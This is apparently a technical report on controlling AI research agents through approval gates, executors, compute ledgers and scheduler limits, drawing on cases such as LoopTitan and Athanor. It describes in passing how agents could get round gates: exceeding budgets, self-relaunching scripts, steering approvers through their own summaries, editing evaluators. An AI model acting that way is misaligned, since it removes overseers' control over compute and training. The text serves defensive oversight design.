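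When the run ends, the executor puts the scores, logs and checkpoints in a folder that the agent can read. These files do not authorize any action. However, some checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so the team needs a format that holds only numbers if the checkpoints are to be only data.

### Older ideas behind the design

Programmers have long had a rule for keeping questions apart from actions. Bertrand Meyer calls it command-query separation, and in *Principles of Library Design* (2003) he states it as "Asking a question shouldn't change the answer". A query returns a result without changing anything, while a command changes something and returns no result.

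Meyer's example of a violation is getint, a function that reads the next number from the input. If getint() returns 2, then getint() + getint() is usually not 4, because the second call reads the next number. Meyer splits the function into a command that reads the next number and a query that returns the last number read, however many times it is called.

In a research pipeline, analysis consists of queries, and only the executor issues commands. In ordinary programs, this separation lets programmers put queries anywhere and reorder them with much more confidence, as Fowler (2005) explains in *Command Query Separation*. Similarly, the team can restart an analysing agent that crashes halfway through, and the agent can repeat an analysis ten times if the result is uncertain. Neither would be safe if one of the steps also launched a job.

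Fowler breaks the rule of separating queries from commands for one convenient operation, "popping" a stack, which removes the top item and returns it in one step. Pipelines have similar operations. A tool that fetches the next free machine may also reserve it, even though it looks like a query in a list of tools. Splitting the tool into a query ("which machines are free?") and a proposal ("reserve this one") adds one step.

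Infrastructure engineers apply the same separation to larger actions. Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, sets up servers from a written description. Its plan command works out what would have to change without making the changes. An engineer can save that plan to a file and apply it later, and Terraform makes only the changes in the file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, nobody can add options at that stage. Terraform skips the confirmation prompt because passing it the file counts as approval.

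That makes sense when the person who passes the file has read it. An agent that could both write the plan and run the apply command would be approving its own plan. The proposal design keeps Terraform's frozen plan and adds a signature from someone other than the planner.

The third idea, capabilities, concerns the executor. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler could also write to the company's billing file, which ordinary users could not. A user who named the billing file as the debugging file could make the compiler overwrite the bills, because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission to write there. Lecture slides with the same title trace the fault to the compiler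 acting partly on the user's permissions and partly on its own.

A capability is a reference to a particular object that also carries permission to use it. Under this scheme, the user would give the compiler an opened file instead of a file name. A user could pass the billing file only if they already had access to it.

Like the compiler, the executor has broad permissions and acts on names supplied by someone else, in this case an agent. If the agent wrote "registry/current" as the output folder, an executor without safeguards would replace the model that the chatbot uses, even though the agent could not have changed that model itself. The checker's rule about paths catches this case, but only because somebody thought to include it. It is safer for the executor to start each job with access only to the inputs and the one output folder in the proposal, so that a wrong path makes the job fail.

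### A laboratory agent with a log of its refusals

The fullest account of such a boundary in use is *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, in which Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent at the University of Toronto to a chemistry instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components. An injection, which measures one sample, is the equivalent of a computing job here because it takes machine time and nobody can undo it.

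The task was to find which of six oxidants, at which of four strengths, produced the most of a particular dye. With four controls, this took 28 wells (small sample containers) on one plate, which people prepared by hand. The agent used the researcher's requirements to draft the campaign's limits, which covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and a maximum of 20 injections. The researcher approved these limits on a card and turned on agent execution with a separate switch. The agent could then choose, submit and interpret measurements without asking for approval each time.

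Every request for an injection passes four checks in order:

1. **Agent process.** The software that hosts the agent checks the request's format, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the instrument method.
2. **Backend.** A records service confirms that the sample exists and that the request stays within the researcher's own projects, then creates an entry for the measurement.
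3. **Device service.** A program on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument and checks its state, the queue and the list of approved methods.
4. **Submission check.** The system polls the instrument's status immediately, to catch a run that failed to start.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| What the agent attempted | Refusals | Refused by |
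|---|---|---|
| An injection before the researcher had enabled execution | 1 | Agent process |
| Starting a campaign that already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| Repeating an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| Submitting a well that was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Submitting while another session held the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| Adding a run to a full queue | 1 | Device service |

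Only the first refusal concerned permission. In that case, the agent had decided on an injection, but the switch was off, so nothing happened. The agent then posted its request in the shared project room and left the decision to the researcher, which made its conclusion a proposal rather than an action.

The other 11 refusals were for duplicates and collisions. These would probably make up most of a checker's work in a computing pipeline too. An agent that gets no answer tends to try again, and a fixed rule can block repeat copies of a job without anyone judging its scientific merit.

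The agent never tried to exceed the injection limit or use an unapproved method, so the campaign did not test those two checks. Liu and colleagues describe the campaign limits only as part of the first check, inside the software that hosts the agent. If a bug let a request skip that software, the device service would still enforce the approved methods and the queue, but not the injection limit. A sturdier version would repeat the limit check in the device service, which acts as the executor.

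The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A background program woke the agent whenever a new batch of measurements finished, so results led to further injections without human intervention, but only within the wells, method and total that the researcher had approved. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the log, so the checks had nothing to refuse for at least seven and a half hours of this period. This is good evidence that approved limits let work continue overnight, but weaker evidence that the limits would hold against an agent that tried to exceed them.

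The most instructive event came about 20 minutes after the researcher approved the campaign, when the researcher asked for every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval workflow. The software then enforced it just as it had enforced the original limit.

The campaign ended without problems after exactly 20 injections, so it never needed the extra ten. But the edit showed that the limit was whatever number was in the record at the time. With a signed hash, the edited limits would no longer have matched their approval, and the executor would have stopped until the researcher signed the new version. The interface would also have to make signing easy, because a researcher with a plate in the machine and no "amend" button will have a good reason to bypass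 the check, and will find a way to do it.

*Structured Authority Injection* (2026), a design for people supervising robots, shows what such a button could do. It turns a supervisor's correction into a typed record, which the server validates before it takes effect. The agent can read the active records but cannot create, change or delete them. The laboratory's change from 20 to 30 could easily be stored as one of these records, with the time and the researcher's name.

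The log also shows that the campaign limit did not cap total use of the instrument. Before the researcher approved the campaign, the agent had already submitted 11 single injections through a different route, which the execution switch opened and the limit did not cover. These injections were legitimate, and the researchers report them openly. In a computing pipeline, the executor should add up the use from every kind of job.

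Limits on injections need not make the science worse. Because the campaign had measured every well, Liu and colleagues could replay the data to the same agent through a simulated instrument, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. The agent identified the best condition in every replay that allowed eight or more. It typically measured that condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the single replay with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. This was only one run on one plate, but it suggests that the choice of limit also influences how the agent searches.

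### When an approved job runs the agent's own code

Liu and colleagues' agent picked from 28 wells and one approved method, so a valid request described nearly everything that would happen. A training proposal describes less, because its code field only identifies a script, which the agent may have written an hour earlier. The checker can confirm every field without determining what the script does. The self-relaunching script in Sakana AI's 2024 system would have passed, because it was the expected file in the expected location.

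Santos-Grueiro classes patches, shell commands and generated code as "effect-bearing" because they look like data but change what happens. Santos-Grueiro's system requires authorisation for the exact effect as well as for the fields. In a test on 400 coding tasks, the agents completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised action got through. For an edit to a code repository, the exact effect is the set of changed lines, which a rule or a person can inspect. But the effect of a training script is whatever happens over the next three days, and no general method can determine that by reading the code.

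Scanning the code helps a little. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) searches newly generated code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses for approval if it finds one. This catches an agent that calls the "write to database" tool directly, but it would miss a script that reaches the same database by a route not on the scanner's list, and ordinary code can use many such routes.

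Another approach keeps the agent's code out of the job. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model produces only a structured statement of what the scientist wants, ordinary code builds the workflow from it, and people validate the workflow before it runs. Similarly, a training pipeline could let the agent choose a learning rate, a model size and a dataset, while a tested script does the rest. This is a strong protection, and it barely limits routine sweeps over settings. But it rules out most of what makes research agents interesting, such as trying a new kind of layer.

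For new code, the remaining defence is to limit what the job can reach. The full run in the example has eight GPUs, 72 hours, one output folder and no network. The script might still not do what the agent's note describes. It could train a different model or waste all 576 GPU-hours, but it couldn't publish the model, start another job or put anything into service. The approver should therefore decide whether to accept the worst that the script could do with those resources.

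### Recommendations that steer the person who reads them

An agent with no credentials can still influence what people do through what it writes. In the Toronto laboratory, the approval card showed the wells, the budget and the method, which the software would enforce. It also showed the objective, in text that the agent had derived from the researcher's message. That text was harmless in this campaign, but in general the agent requesting approval is also describing what the person is being asked to approve.

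Kodathala and colleagues tested how the wording of a request affects approval, using 15 current language models as automated approvers. When the approvers saw the agent's own description of an action, they caught 30% of the harmful requests. When trusted software generated the description from the content of the request, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment included no people, so we can infer little from it about how often a tired researcher would be fooled. It is still strong evidence against letting an AI approver decide from another AI's summary, and the remedy is easy to apply for human approvers too. Software can fill in the card from the fields ("8 GPUs, 72 hours, 576 GPU-hours, nobody else can use the machine") and print the agent's note below, clearly labeled.

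A truthful card doesn't help when the reasoning behind the action is wrong. For example, "The lower learning rate beat the old one" may refer to the luckiest of a hundred runs. Every field of the proposal would be accurate and the hash would match, but the team would spend three days following up a chance result. An agent could also steer the research by proposing only the experiments that favour one answer. Removing the agent's credentials doesn't prevent this, because the influence passes through the approver's judgement.

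### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

The proposal design removes an agent's means of acting, but the agent may still have goals to steer towards. A stricter solution is to build an analyst that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system meant to meet this standard, called Scientist AI. It would only explain observations and estimate how probable various statements are. Yoshua Bengio now works on the idea at LawZero, a research organisation.

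Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the system: helping human scientists, checking the actions of ordinary agents, and helping to build more capable AI safely. They argue that a lab could turn the system's probabilities into experimental designs, so scientific discovery would not need an agent trained to pursue rewards.

The training data would distinguish facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example "Company X stated that its product is safe", which would be included as evidence that the company made the statement but leaves open whether the product is safe. A model trained on ordinary text learns to continue it as a person would, including people's motives for writing it. The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, would instead learn to explain those motives.

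In a research pipeline, the Predictor could stand beside the checker as a guardrail. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the surrounding software compares them with thresholds before it allows the patch. The guardrail in the newest version of the theory, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares the odds of harm from releasing an output with the odds from withholding it:

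log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α → withhold

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an output would raise the chance of some harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and the guardrail would withhold the output if that increase exceeded α, a threshold set by people. A threshold on the change in log-odds is sensitive to increases in very small risks, which suits rare but serious harms.

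The main objection is that a good predictor might learn to influence the world. A system trained to minimise its errors could do so by making events easier to predict. If a laboratory used its forecasts to choose experiments, for instance, the system would make fewer errors by favouring experiments with foreseeable results. Training would have produced that goal without anyone specifying it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that this can happen only if training rewards it, and they design the training so that it never does. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its developers never score it on what happened after they used its predictions, and they may not use such outcomes to choose between checkpoints. Later events can enter only as ordinary observations in a future training run's dataset. As a further precaution, the 2025 proposal has the Predictor make predictions about an imagined world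 in which the system doesn't exist or affects nothing.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The 2026 paper bounds that probability:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. As a hypothetical example, if one in a billion were dangerous and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured R or C, but they argue that R is tiny, because a serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small, because nothing in training selects for such errors.

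The reply answers the objection as stated, since a system that never gains from influencing events has no evident reason to learn to influence them. But the reply depends heavily on the developers' discipline, which is harder to maintain in a research loop. For example, a team might naturally try two Predictors for a month and keep the one whose suggested experiments turned out better. That would select a Predictor for the consequences of its outputs, which the design forbids.

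Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting raw text into marked claims and facts, but gives no finished algorithm. Its guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters most for an automated laboratory, because something still has to start the runs. Bengio and colleagues assign that job to explicit, auditable code outside the Predictor. That code would need much the same approvals and restricted credentials as any other executor.

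## Releasing compute under approved plans and budgets

An executor starts any job that carries a valid approval, so a team must decide whether each approval covers one job or a whole plan with a budget.

### One job or a whole plan

The choice depends on how long the work would wait for an answer, how much a bad job could waste, and how far the research could drift before anyone looked at it.

Waiting costs money because a rented GPU costs the same idle or busy. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a four-day campaign of experiments run by agents, prices a GPU-hour at $3.49. At that price, leaving an eight-GPU machine idle for a 12-hour night costs $335. For the three-person team in the earlier examples, a short run of half a GPU-hour costs $1.75, and a full run of 576 GPU-hours costs about $2,010.

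Let L be the cost of a job, W the cost of waiting for an answer, and p the chance that the approver would rightly refuse. Counting only GPU time, it pays to ask when

p × L > W

If the machine stands idle all night, asking for approval of the full run saves money only if more than one in six such runs should be refused. Asking about the short run never saves money. If someone answers within an hour, W falls to $28 and the threshold for the full run falls to 1.4%. If other jobs can use the machine while the agent waits, W is close to zero. So the team should require approval for full runs and let short ones go ahead, and the agent should send its requests before people go home.

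The formula leaves out the approver's time, which is often scarcer than GPU time, and any harm beyond the wasted GPU hours. It also leaves out drift. An agent that picks each experiment based on the last one may, by the fortieth, be studying something quite different from what the person intended. Someone who approves every job has forty chances to notice this, while someone who approved only a total budget has no chance to notice until the money is spent.

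*AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model proposes experiments, others run them on a GPU cluster, and an ordinary program queues the work around the clock with no human involvement. A campaign ends after 20 experiments in a row without improvement or when the budget runs out, and every campaign in the paper ended because of the budget. The budget capped the cost but did not limit what the agents investigated. To limit that too, the approval has to specify a research question as well as an amount.

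### Four gates in the LoopTitan project

*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that approved plans and budgets together. The team studied whether a language model improves when its data passes through the same layers more than once. They found that nearly all the gains others had reported came from accompanying changes, such as making the model deeper and narrower. Researchers and AI agents worked together in the public discussion threads of a GitHub repository, under a protocol called CVSM (Controlled-Variable State Machine), which the team has released separately.

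For each study, the researchers wrote or approved a specification. It names the models to compare and the only ways in which they may differ. It lists the settings that every run must share, with a reason for each, and the settings that may vary, with a rule for each. It also fixes the criteria for an answer and a budget in GPU-hours. The researchers kept four decisions for themselves, although they could delegate them:

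1. They approve new work, and any change to what a study compares, holds fixed or lets vary.
2. They merge changes to the code. An agent may merge a change only if the researchers have delegated that merge, the newest review passes the latest version, and the change touches no protected file.
3. They decide whether a batch of runs may exceed its budget. The hours used so far, including those of failed runs, count towards the total before each launch.
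4. They conclude a study.

The protected files hold the configurations, the data, the evaluation and the rules themselves. Protecting the evaluation matters most here, because an agent that could change how runs are scored could satisfy any criterion in the specification.

When an agent reaches a gate or finds it cannot follow the specification, it stops and sends the question to the researchers with its evidence, at most three options and a recommendation. Otherwise, it writes code, reviews changes and runs experiments without asking.

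A run's record exists before the run enters the GPU queue. It fixes the code version, the full configuration, and hashes of the software environment and the data. A program called the checker then compares these records with the specification. It doesn't use agents' accounts of what ran, so an agent that misdescribes a run, by mistake or on purpose, doesn't affect the result. The checker reports undeclared differences between runs, missing or wrong values for settings that should be fixed, and runs that match either no model in the specification or more than one.

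The public record covers 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days, including 31 runs that failed or were killed. Approving each run separately would have required about 13 decisions a day, whenever the agents were ready. With specifications, the researchers had to approve only 12 plans, plus the merges and changes they had not delegated.

In one study, the team published a specification for testing the effect of the model's shape, along with four predictions, at 10:28 UTC on 3 November 2026. The researchers then gave the instruction to merge eight configurations. By 13:42, all eight runs had started and had been checked against the specification. All eight finished, and the checker found no departure from the specification. Together they took 315 GPU-hours, just under half of the 640 that the budget allowed.

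The same study's results show why the step of concluding a study needs a gate. One prediction was that halving the output of certain layers would lower the model's error by more than 2 thousandths of a bit per byte. With a single random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices), the error fell by 4.0 thousandths, so the prediction held as registered. Averaged over three seeds, it fell by only 1.4 thousandths, which is within the noise. A pipeline that released more compute whenever a prediction held would have released it for follow-up work because of one lucky seed. FARS, an automated research system, uses an automated verdict to release further experiments in roughly this way.

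### Rules in code and rules that agents follow

Code enforces only some of these rules:

| Rule | What keeps it |
|---|---|
| A change may touch only the files that its task covers | Code: a guard rejects any other change |
| A run's parameters stay as first recorded | Code: nobody can edit them after the record exists |
| Every run must match the specification | Code finds the mismatch, but the agent has to act on it |
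| Work stops at the four gates | Agents follow the rule |

The checker in the third row cannot stop a run, so any protection depends on the agent. After launching a batch, the agent is supposed to run the check again and stop every run that breaks a fixed setting or matches no single model. It should return undeclared differences to the researchers, stopping the runs first if the differences could harm the results. If the agent skips the check or ignores its output, the runs continue.

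The budget gate has the same weakness. The agents launch the runs themselves, so they have access to the GPUs and could exceed the budget with one more command. Tian and colleagues were studying model design, not testing their gates, so their 482 orderly runs show that cooperative agents can work this way for a month but provide much less evidence about an agent that misreads the budget or decides that one extra run is justified.

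The launching program already writes a record before each run gets a GPU. With a small change, it could also compare the batch with the budget at that moment and stop if the batch exceeds it, provided that the team made the program the executor.

### Two agents and one remaining balance

Even a budget check in code can fail if it adds up the wrong hours. The first eight runs averaged 39.4 GPU-hours each, leaving 325 of the 640 GPU-hours in the budget. Eight more runs of the same size would bring the total to 630, and nine more would bring it to about 669, so the agent may launch eight without asking but has to ask about the ninth.

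Now suppose two agents are working on the study. Each adds up the hours used so far, finds 325 remaining and launches eight runs. Both have followed the rule, but the study uses 945 GPU-hours, 305 over the approved budget. This didn't happen in the project, but the third gate, as Tian and colleagues describe it, counts used hours, and they mention no step that reserves hours for runs just launched.

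This can go wrong even when the agents act at different times. In the mailing-list thread *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, a user tested Slurm, a widely used cluster job scheduler, and found that the counter for a group's total use changed only when a job finished. With three-day runs, a balance based on such a counter could be three days out of date.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the same race with calls to a language model. Three workers shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23. Each worker checked the balance before its call and recorded the usage afterwards. All three checks showed the full budget, so all three calls went ahead, using 69 units in total in each of the 30 trials. When each worker had to lock the balance and reserve an estimated 31 units before calling, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical,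 so they show how the failure works but not how often it happens. But 11 of the 110 entries in Khan's catalogue of budget problems in real agent software involve work distributed to several agents like this.

Showing agents how much of their budget they have used is less effective than enforcing the limit in software. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a task with a shared limit of 20 command runs. Teams with neither a live count nor an enforced limit made between 57 and 72 runs. Showing teams the live count cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused any command after the twentieth, all five teams stopped at exactly 20 runs, after as many as 32 refused attempts. Their average score was about the same as before (0.874 against 0.860). The sample was small, with five runs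 per arm.

The remedy is to reserve hours before launch. The executor keeps a ledger and accepts a request only if

used + reserved + requested ≤ budget

For the two agents, the ledger would look like this:

| Event | Used | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the balance | 315 | 0 | 325 |
| Agent A requests eight runs, and the executor accepts | 315 | 315 | 10 |
| Agent B requests eight runs, and the executor refuses | 315 | 315 | 10 |
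| Agent A's runs finish | 630 | 0 | 10 |

The executor has to check the balance and make the reservation as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests could both pass the check before either reservation is recorded, and together exceed the balance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a design for commitments that agents cannot break, traces this combined check and reservation to the escrow method that O'Neil published for databases in 1986.

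### How much to reserve

An average is a poor basis for a reservation because some runs will exceed it. The safe figure is the most a job can use, which is its number of GPUs multiplied by its time limit, as long as the scheduler stops the job at that limit. This maximum is easier to calculate for GPU jobs than for calls to a language model, where the final cost depends on how much the model writes. Khan's default estimator reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost of a call.

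Reserving extra GPU-hours as a precaution can still exclude a run. If the executor reserved 10% more than the average for each LoopTitan run, or 43.3 GPU-hours, only seven would fit into the remaining 325. Any margin above about 3% excludes the eighth. This mostly causes a delay, since finished runs return what they didn't use. After seven runs at the usual 39.4, about 49 GPU-hours would be free, enough to reserve for the eighth.

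A plan should also reserve the cost of evaluating its results. Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, a study of a simulated research loop, calculate how many more training steps a run can afford:

n = ⌊(B − H − e) / r⌋

Here B is the budget, H is the hours already charged, e is the GPU-hours needed for the final evaluation, r is the GPU-hours needed for one step, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 100 GPU-hours remain, an hour of training on eight GPUs uses 8, and evaluation uses 6. The run can train for 11 more hours and still be evaluated. Without the reservation it could train for 12, which would leave 4 GPU-hours, too few for the evaluation. Ma and Wu state that their bound holds only if no unreserved work runs at the same time, so it also needs the shared ledger.

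Dividing the budget in advance removes the need for a shared balance. Each of the two agents could launch four runs with 162.5 GPU-hours, but one may run out while the other has hours to spare. In Khan's experiment, splitting the 60 units gave each worker 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could make a call. With 100 units, all three could. In Heng's task, separate quotas of 14 and 6 commands worked as well as the shared count, and no team went over. Fixed shares suit agents whose needs are known in advance, while a shared ledger suits agents that compete for whatever is left.

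Whichever method a team uses, it has to count what the budget is meant to limit. In Heng's first round of tests, the guard counted entries in an internal tally that the task already limited, while the teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands against a limit of 20. Slurm's limits can also miss usage. According to *Resource Limits*, the official guide from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, a limit on a specific type of GPU does not apply to a job that requests a GPU without naming a type, even if the scheduler assigns one of the limited type. The count should also include failed attempts, as it does in *TSFLab* (2026), a workbench for forecasting research that counts every attempt against the budget.

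### Limits on jobs that have already started

A ledger controls what starts, but a job can still overrun, multiply or outlive its purpose. The limits on running jobs have to sit in the scheduler or the operating system, where the agent's code cannot edit them. Slurm offers several:

| What it limits | Slurm setting |
|---|---|
| Total resource time for a group, past and present | GrpTRESMins |
| Resource time that running jobs may still use | GrpTRESRunMins |
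| Length of one job | MaxWallDurationPerJob |
| Jobs running or waiting | MaxSubmitJobs |

Slurm enforces none of these limits for a user or account until an administrator turns enforcement on. Under the first setting, past use also decays over time, so a budget of 640 GPU-hours slowly refills unless the administrator chooses an option that prevents it. This decay helps share a cluster fairly, but it would let an agent exceed an approved plan by waiting.

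A hard stop can also waste compute hours, because a run stopped at 98% may leave nothing usable. The LoopTitan team never stops a run to save budget. Slurm's "safe" mode has much the same effect because it starts a job only if the remaining budget lets it finish. But safe mode won't kill a job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit afterwards, so a team that uses it still needs a time limit on each job and a separate way to cancel one.

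*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that checks a script's syntax before sending it to the cluster, so syntax errors use no GPU time. The system also marks a run as invalid if training exceeds its time budget by more than five seconds, which removes the incentive to run slightly over.

Child processes need their own cap, which the operating system can enforce by limiting how many processes a job may create. The script that kept relaunching itself in Sakana AI's 2024 system could not have used more GPU-hours than its job had, but it could have exhausted the machine's memory and crashed other people's jobs. Child jobs can use more GPU-hours because each one gets its own allocation. A job without scheduler credentials can't submit child jobs, and the cap on running or waiting jobs is a second barrier if a credential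 leaks. Repair attempts should be capped for similar reasons. AlphaLab allows two attempts to fix a failed experiment before the agents have to move on.

Unused approvals should expire, because the conditions they were based on change. In another of Heng's experiments, a fact changed after an agent had read it but before the agent acted. In all ten cases, the agent acted on the old figure without checking it again, and ordinary policy checks passed. Software that compared what the agent had read with the current state caught all ten. The executor should check the budget, the data version and the machine again at launch, no matter how recently someone approved the job.

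Reservations are a second reason for expiry. If agent A reserves 315 GPU-hours and then crashes, agent B can't start a run even though every machine is idle. Returning the hours after a day without a launch solves this. The expiry must apply only to jobs that haven't started, or the ledger would release hours that a running job is still using.

Crashes can also make the executor launch a job twice. If it fails after sending a job to the scheduler but before recording the launch, it restarts and finds an approved proposal with no job attached. Ma and Wu injected 240 crashes into their simulated loop. The loop recovered the correct scientific result every time, but in 30 cases it repeated a call to the planning program. That was harmless in a simulation but would be expensive if the repeated step were a 576-GPU-hour run. The executor can't determine from its own records whether the launch succeeded,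 but it can label each job with the proposal's one-time number and check the scheduler for that label before trying again.

An orphaned job is one that keeps running after the agent or plan that needed it is gone. Often it is a model server that nobody remembers starting. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance for a Harvard research cluster, warns that an idle model server holds GPUs that others could use. The executor can find orphans by regularly comparing the scheduler's list of jobs with its own ledger. If each plan has its own account entry in Slurm, deleting that entry immediately cancels all of the plan's running and waiting jobs. Lowering the plan's limit to zero would not stop jobs that are already running. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, reduces the problem by giving agents short-lived GPU machines and a total allowance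 of GPU time.

### Whether competition will remove the gates

All of this depends on teams keeping the gates once they find them slow, and the essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they won't. A "tool" AI only gives answers and leaves people to decide whether to act on them, while an "agent" AI acts by itself. Gwern expects agents to win wherever there is competition, because waiting for people limits how fast a tool AI can work. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the incentive to remove them grows.

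The case against having a person approve every job is strong. In the Athanor campaign, where nothing waited for a person, GPUs were idle while waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. An hour's wait before each job would have left them idle for much more of the time.

It is much weaker against limits that software applies. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) measured a typical time of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm an amount in a shared ledger. The test ran in memory on one machine, without the safeguards of a real deployment, but even a delay a thousand times longer would be unnoticeable in a five-hour run. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before people could find the fault in its automated system. A person in the loop would have been too slow, but an automatic cap on total exposure doesn't depend on human reaction time.

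The LoopTitan study gives a rough measure of how much time approving whole plans could save. Launching and checking all eight runs took 3 hours and 14 minutes after the specification was published. If each run used eight GPUs, it lasted about five hours. If all eight also ran side by side, the study took a little over eight hours, and removing that delay entirely would have made it at most 1.7 times as fast. If they ran one after another on a single machine, it would have been 8% faster.

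These are upper bounds, since the interval also includes merging, launching and checking, which would take some time even without gates. But the interval leaves out the time people spent preparing the specification before they published it, and it comes from one study in which nothing went wrong. Still, it shows that a plan can get human approval within a morning.

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent by acting, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Approved limits preserve most of this benefit. An agent approved to spend 325 GPU-hours on a question can still choose each run based on the last one. It only loses the freedom to change the question or the number of hours on its own.

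The competitive pressure remains and will probably increase. If faster hardware cut those five-hour runs to half an hour, the same 3 hours and 14 minutes would make up most of the study, and removing it could make the work about seven times as fast. A team could respond by approving larger plans less often, which would restore the speed but increase the possible loss from one bad approval. The gates may well remain in name while the budgets grow too large to limit anything, because raising a budget in a specification is easier than abolishing a gate, and nobody has to defend it as a change of policy.

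The pressure to skip approvals is weakest for the largest jobs. An hour's wait adds 1.4% to a three-day run, and a day's wait adds about 1% to a three-month one. A competitor who skipped those approvals would gain very little time and risk wasting the most compute through a single mistake.

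## Keeping models from training models without a decision by people

A compute budget limits how much compute a training run uses, but a small run can still produce a model that many people and programs use. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can change a small model's behaviour in half an hour on one GPU. So a pipeline also needs rules about which models an agent may train, what data it may use and what may happen to the result.

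### Three loops and their gates

"AI improving AI" can mean that an agent trains another model, usually a smaller one. It can also mean that an agent's outputs, such as answers, code or transcripts of its work, become training data for its successor. Or an agent may change itself by updating its own weights, replacing the model it runs on or altering the evaluator that scores it. A different conclusion would trigger training in each case, so a person should have to approve it at a different point.

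| Loop | Conclusion that would trigger training | Where a gate can stand |
|---|---|---|
| An agent trains another model | "This recipe scored higher, so build on it" | Before the campaign starts, and again before the trained model leaves the workspace |
| An agent's outputs train its successor | "These examples are good" | Where data enters the training set |
| An agent changes itself | "The model is causing the errors" or "the test is wrong" | At the credentials for writing weights, deploying models and editing the evaluator |

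The evaluator belongs in the last row because training pushes a model towards whatever the evaluator rewards. An agent that can edit the evaluator can therefore change the next model without editing its weights directly.

### Athanor, where agents choose and software runs

*Athanor*, the four-day campaign in which GPUs almost never waited for an agent, is a clear case of agents training another model. Researchers at ByteDance and three American universities gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a one-sentence instruction to train Qwen3-4B-Base to the highest test score they could. Qwen3-4B-Base is a 4-billion-parameter model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each agent had eight GPUs.

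In 104 hours, and at a cost of about $11,800, the agents raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The vendor's instruction-following version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents had not been told about, the two models scored 48.2 and 47.9. These differences are within the noise, so the agents roughly matched the vendor's model.

The agents made every research decision and wrote the training code. They reached the GPUs through a single command, which they used to request jobs, evaluations and data. Ordinary software outside their sandbox ran the jobs, removed benchmark questions from incoming datasets, graded each model with an evaluator the agents could not change, and recorded every request and result. An operator set the goal, decided how long the campaign would run and replaced lost machines.

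This design resembles the one with proposals and an executor, but it has no gate. The software launched each job as soon as its inputs and GPUs were ready, whatever the job was for. If an agent concluded that a recipe deserved another round, training started without a person deciding that it should. Separating the roles kept the agents from altering their own grades, which is important for trusting the result, but it did not require a person to approve training runs.

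Earlier versions of Athanor required an approval for each experiment. The developers deliberately dropped this requirement because they found that it and other prescribed procedures constrained stronger agents more than they helped. They base this on experience, not a measured comparison, but it is plausible given that the campaign ran 500 jobs, nearly five an hour, day and night.

People had approved the campaign as a whole, including the base model, the machines and the rules about data, and the resulting models only had to be tested. Approved limits seem enough for that kind of work. If a team wanted one more decision, a natural point for it was after $2,400 of spending, when the best score had reached about 60. The last six points cost about $8,000, so a request to continue at that point would have made about 80% of the spending depend on a person's decision.

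The operator is a weaker point, because *Athanor* defines the operator as a person or an agent acting for one. The operator's choices strongly steer the research. Nearly 16 hours into the campaign, the operator told the agents that the final result would count the team's best model, and 56 seconds later one of them fetched another agent's checkpoint for the first time. The role should stay with a person, because an agent in it could set the goal and extend the campaign, perhaps without any person having decided anything.

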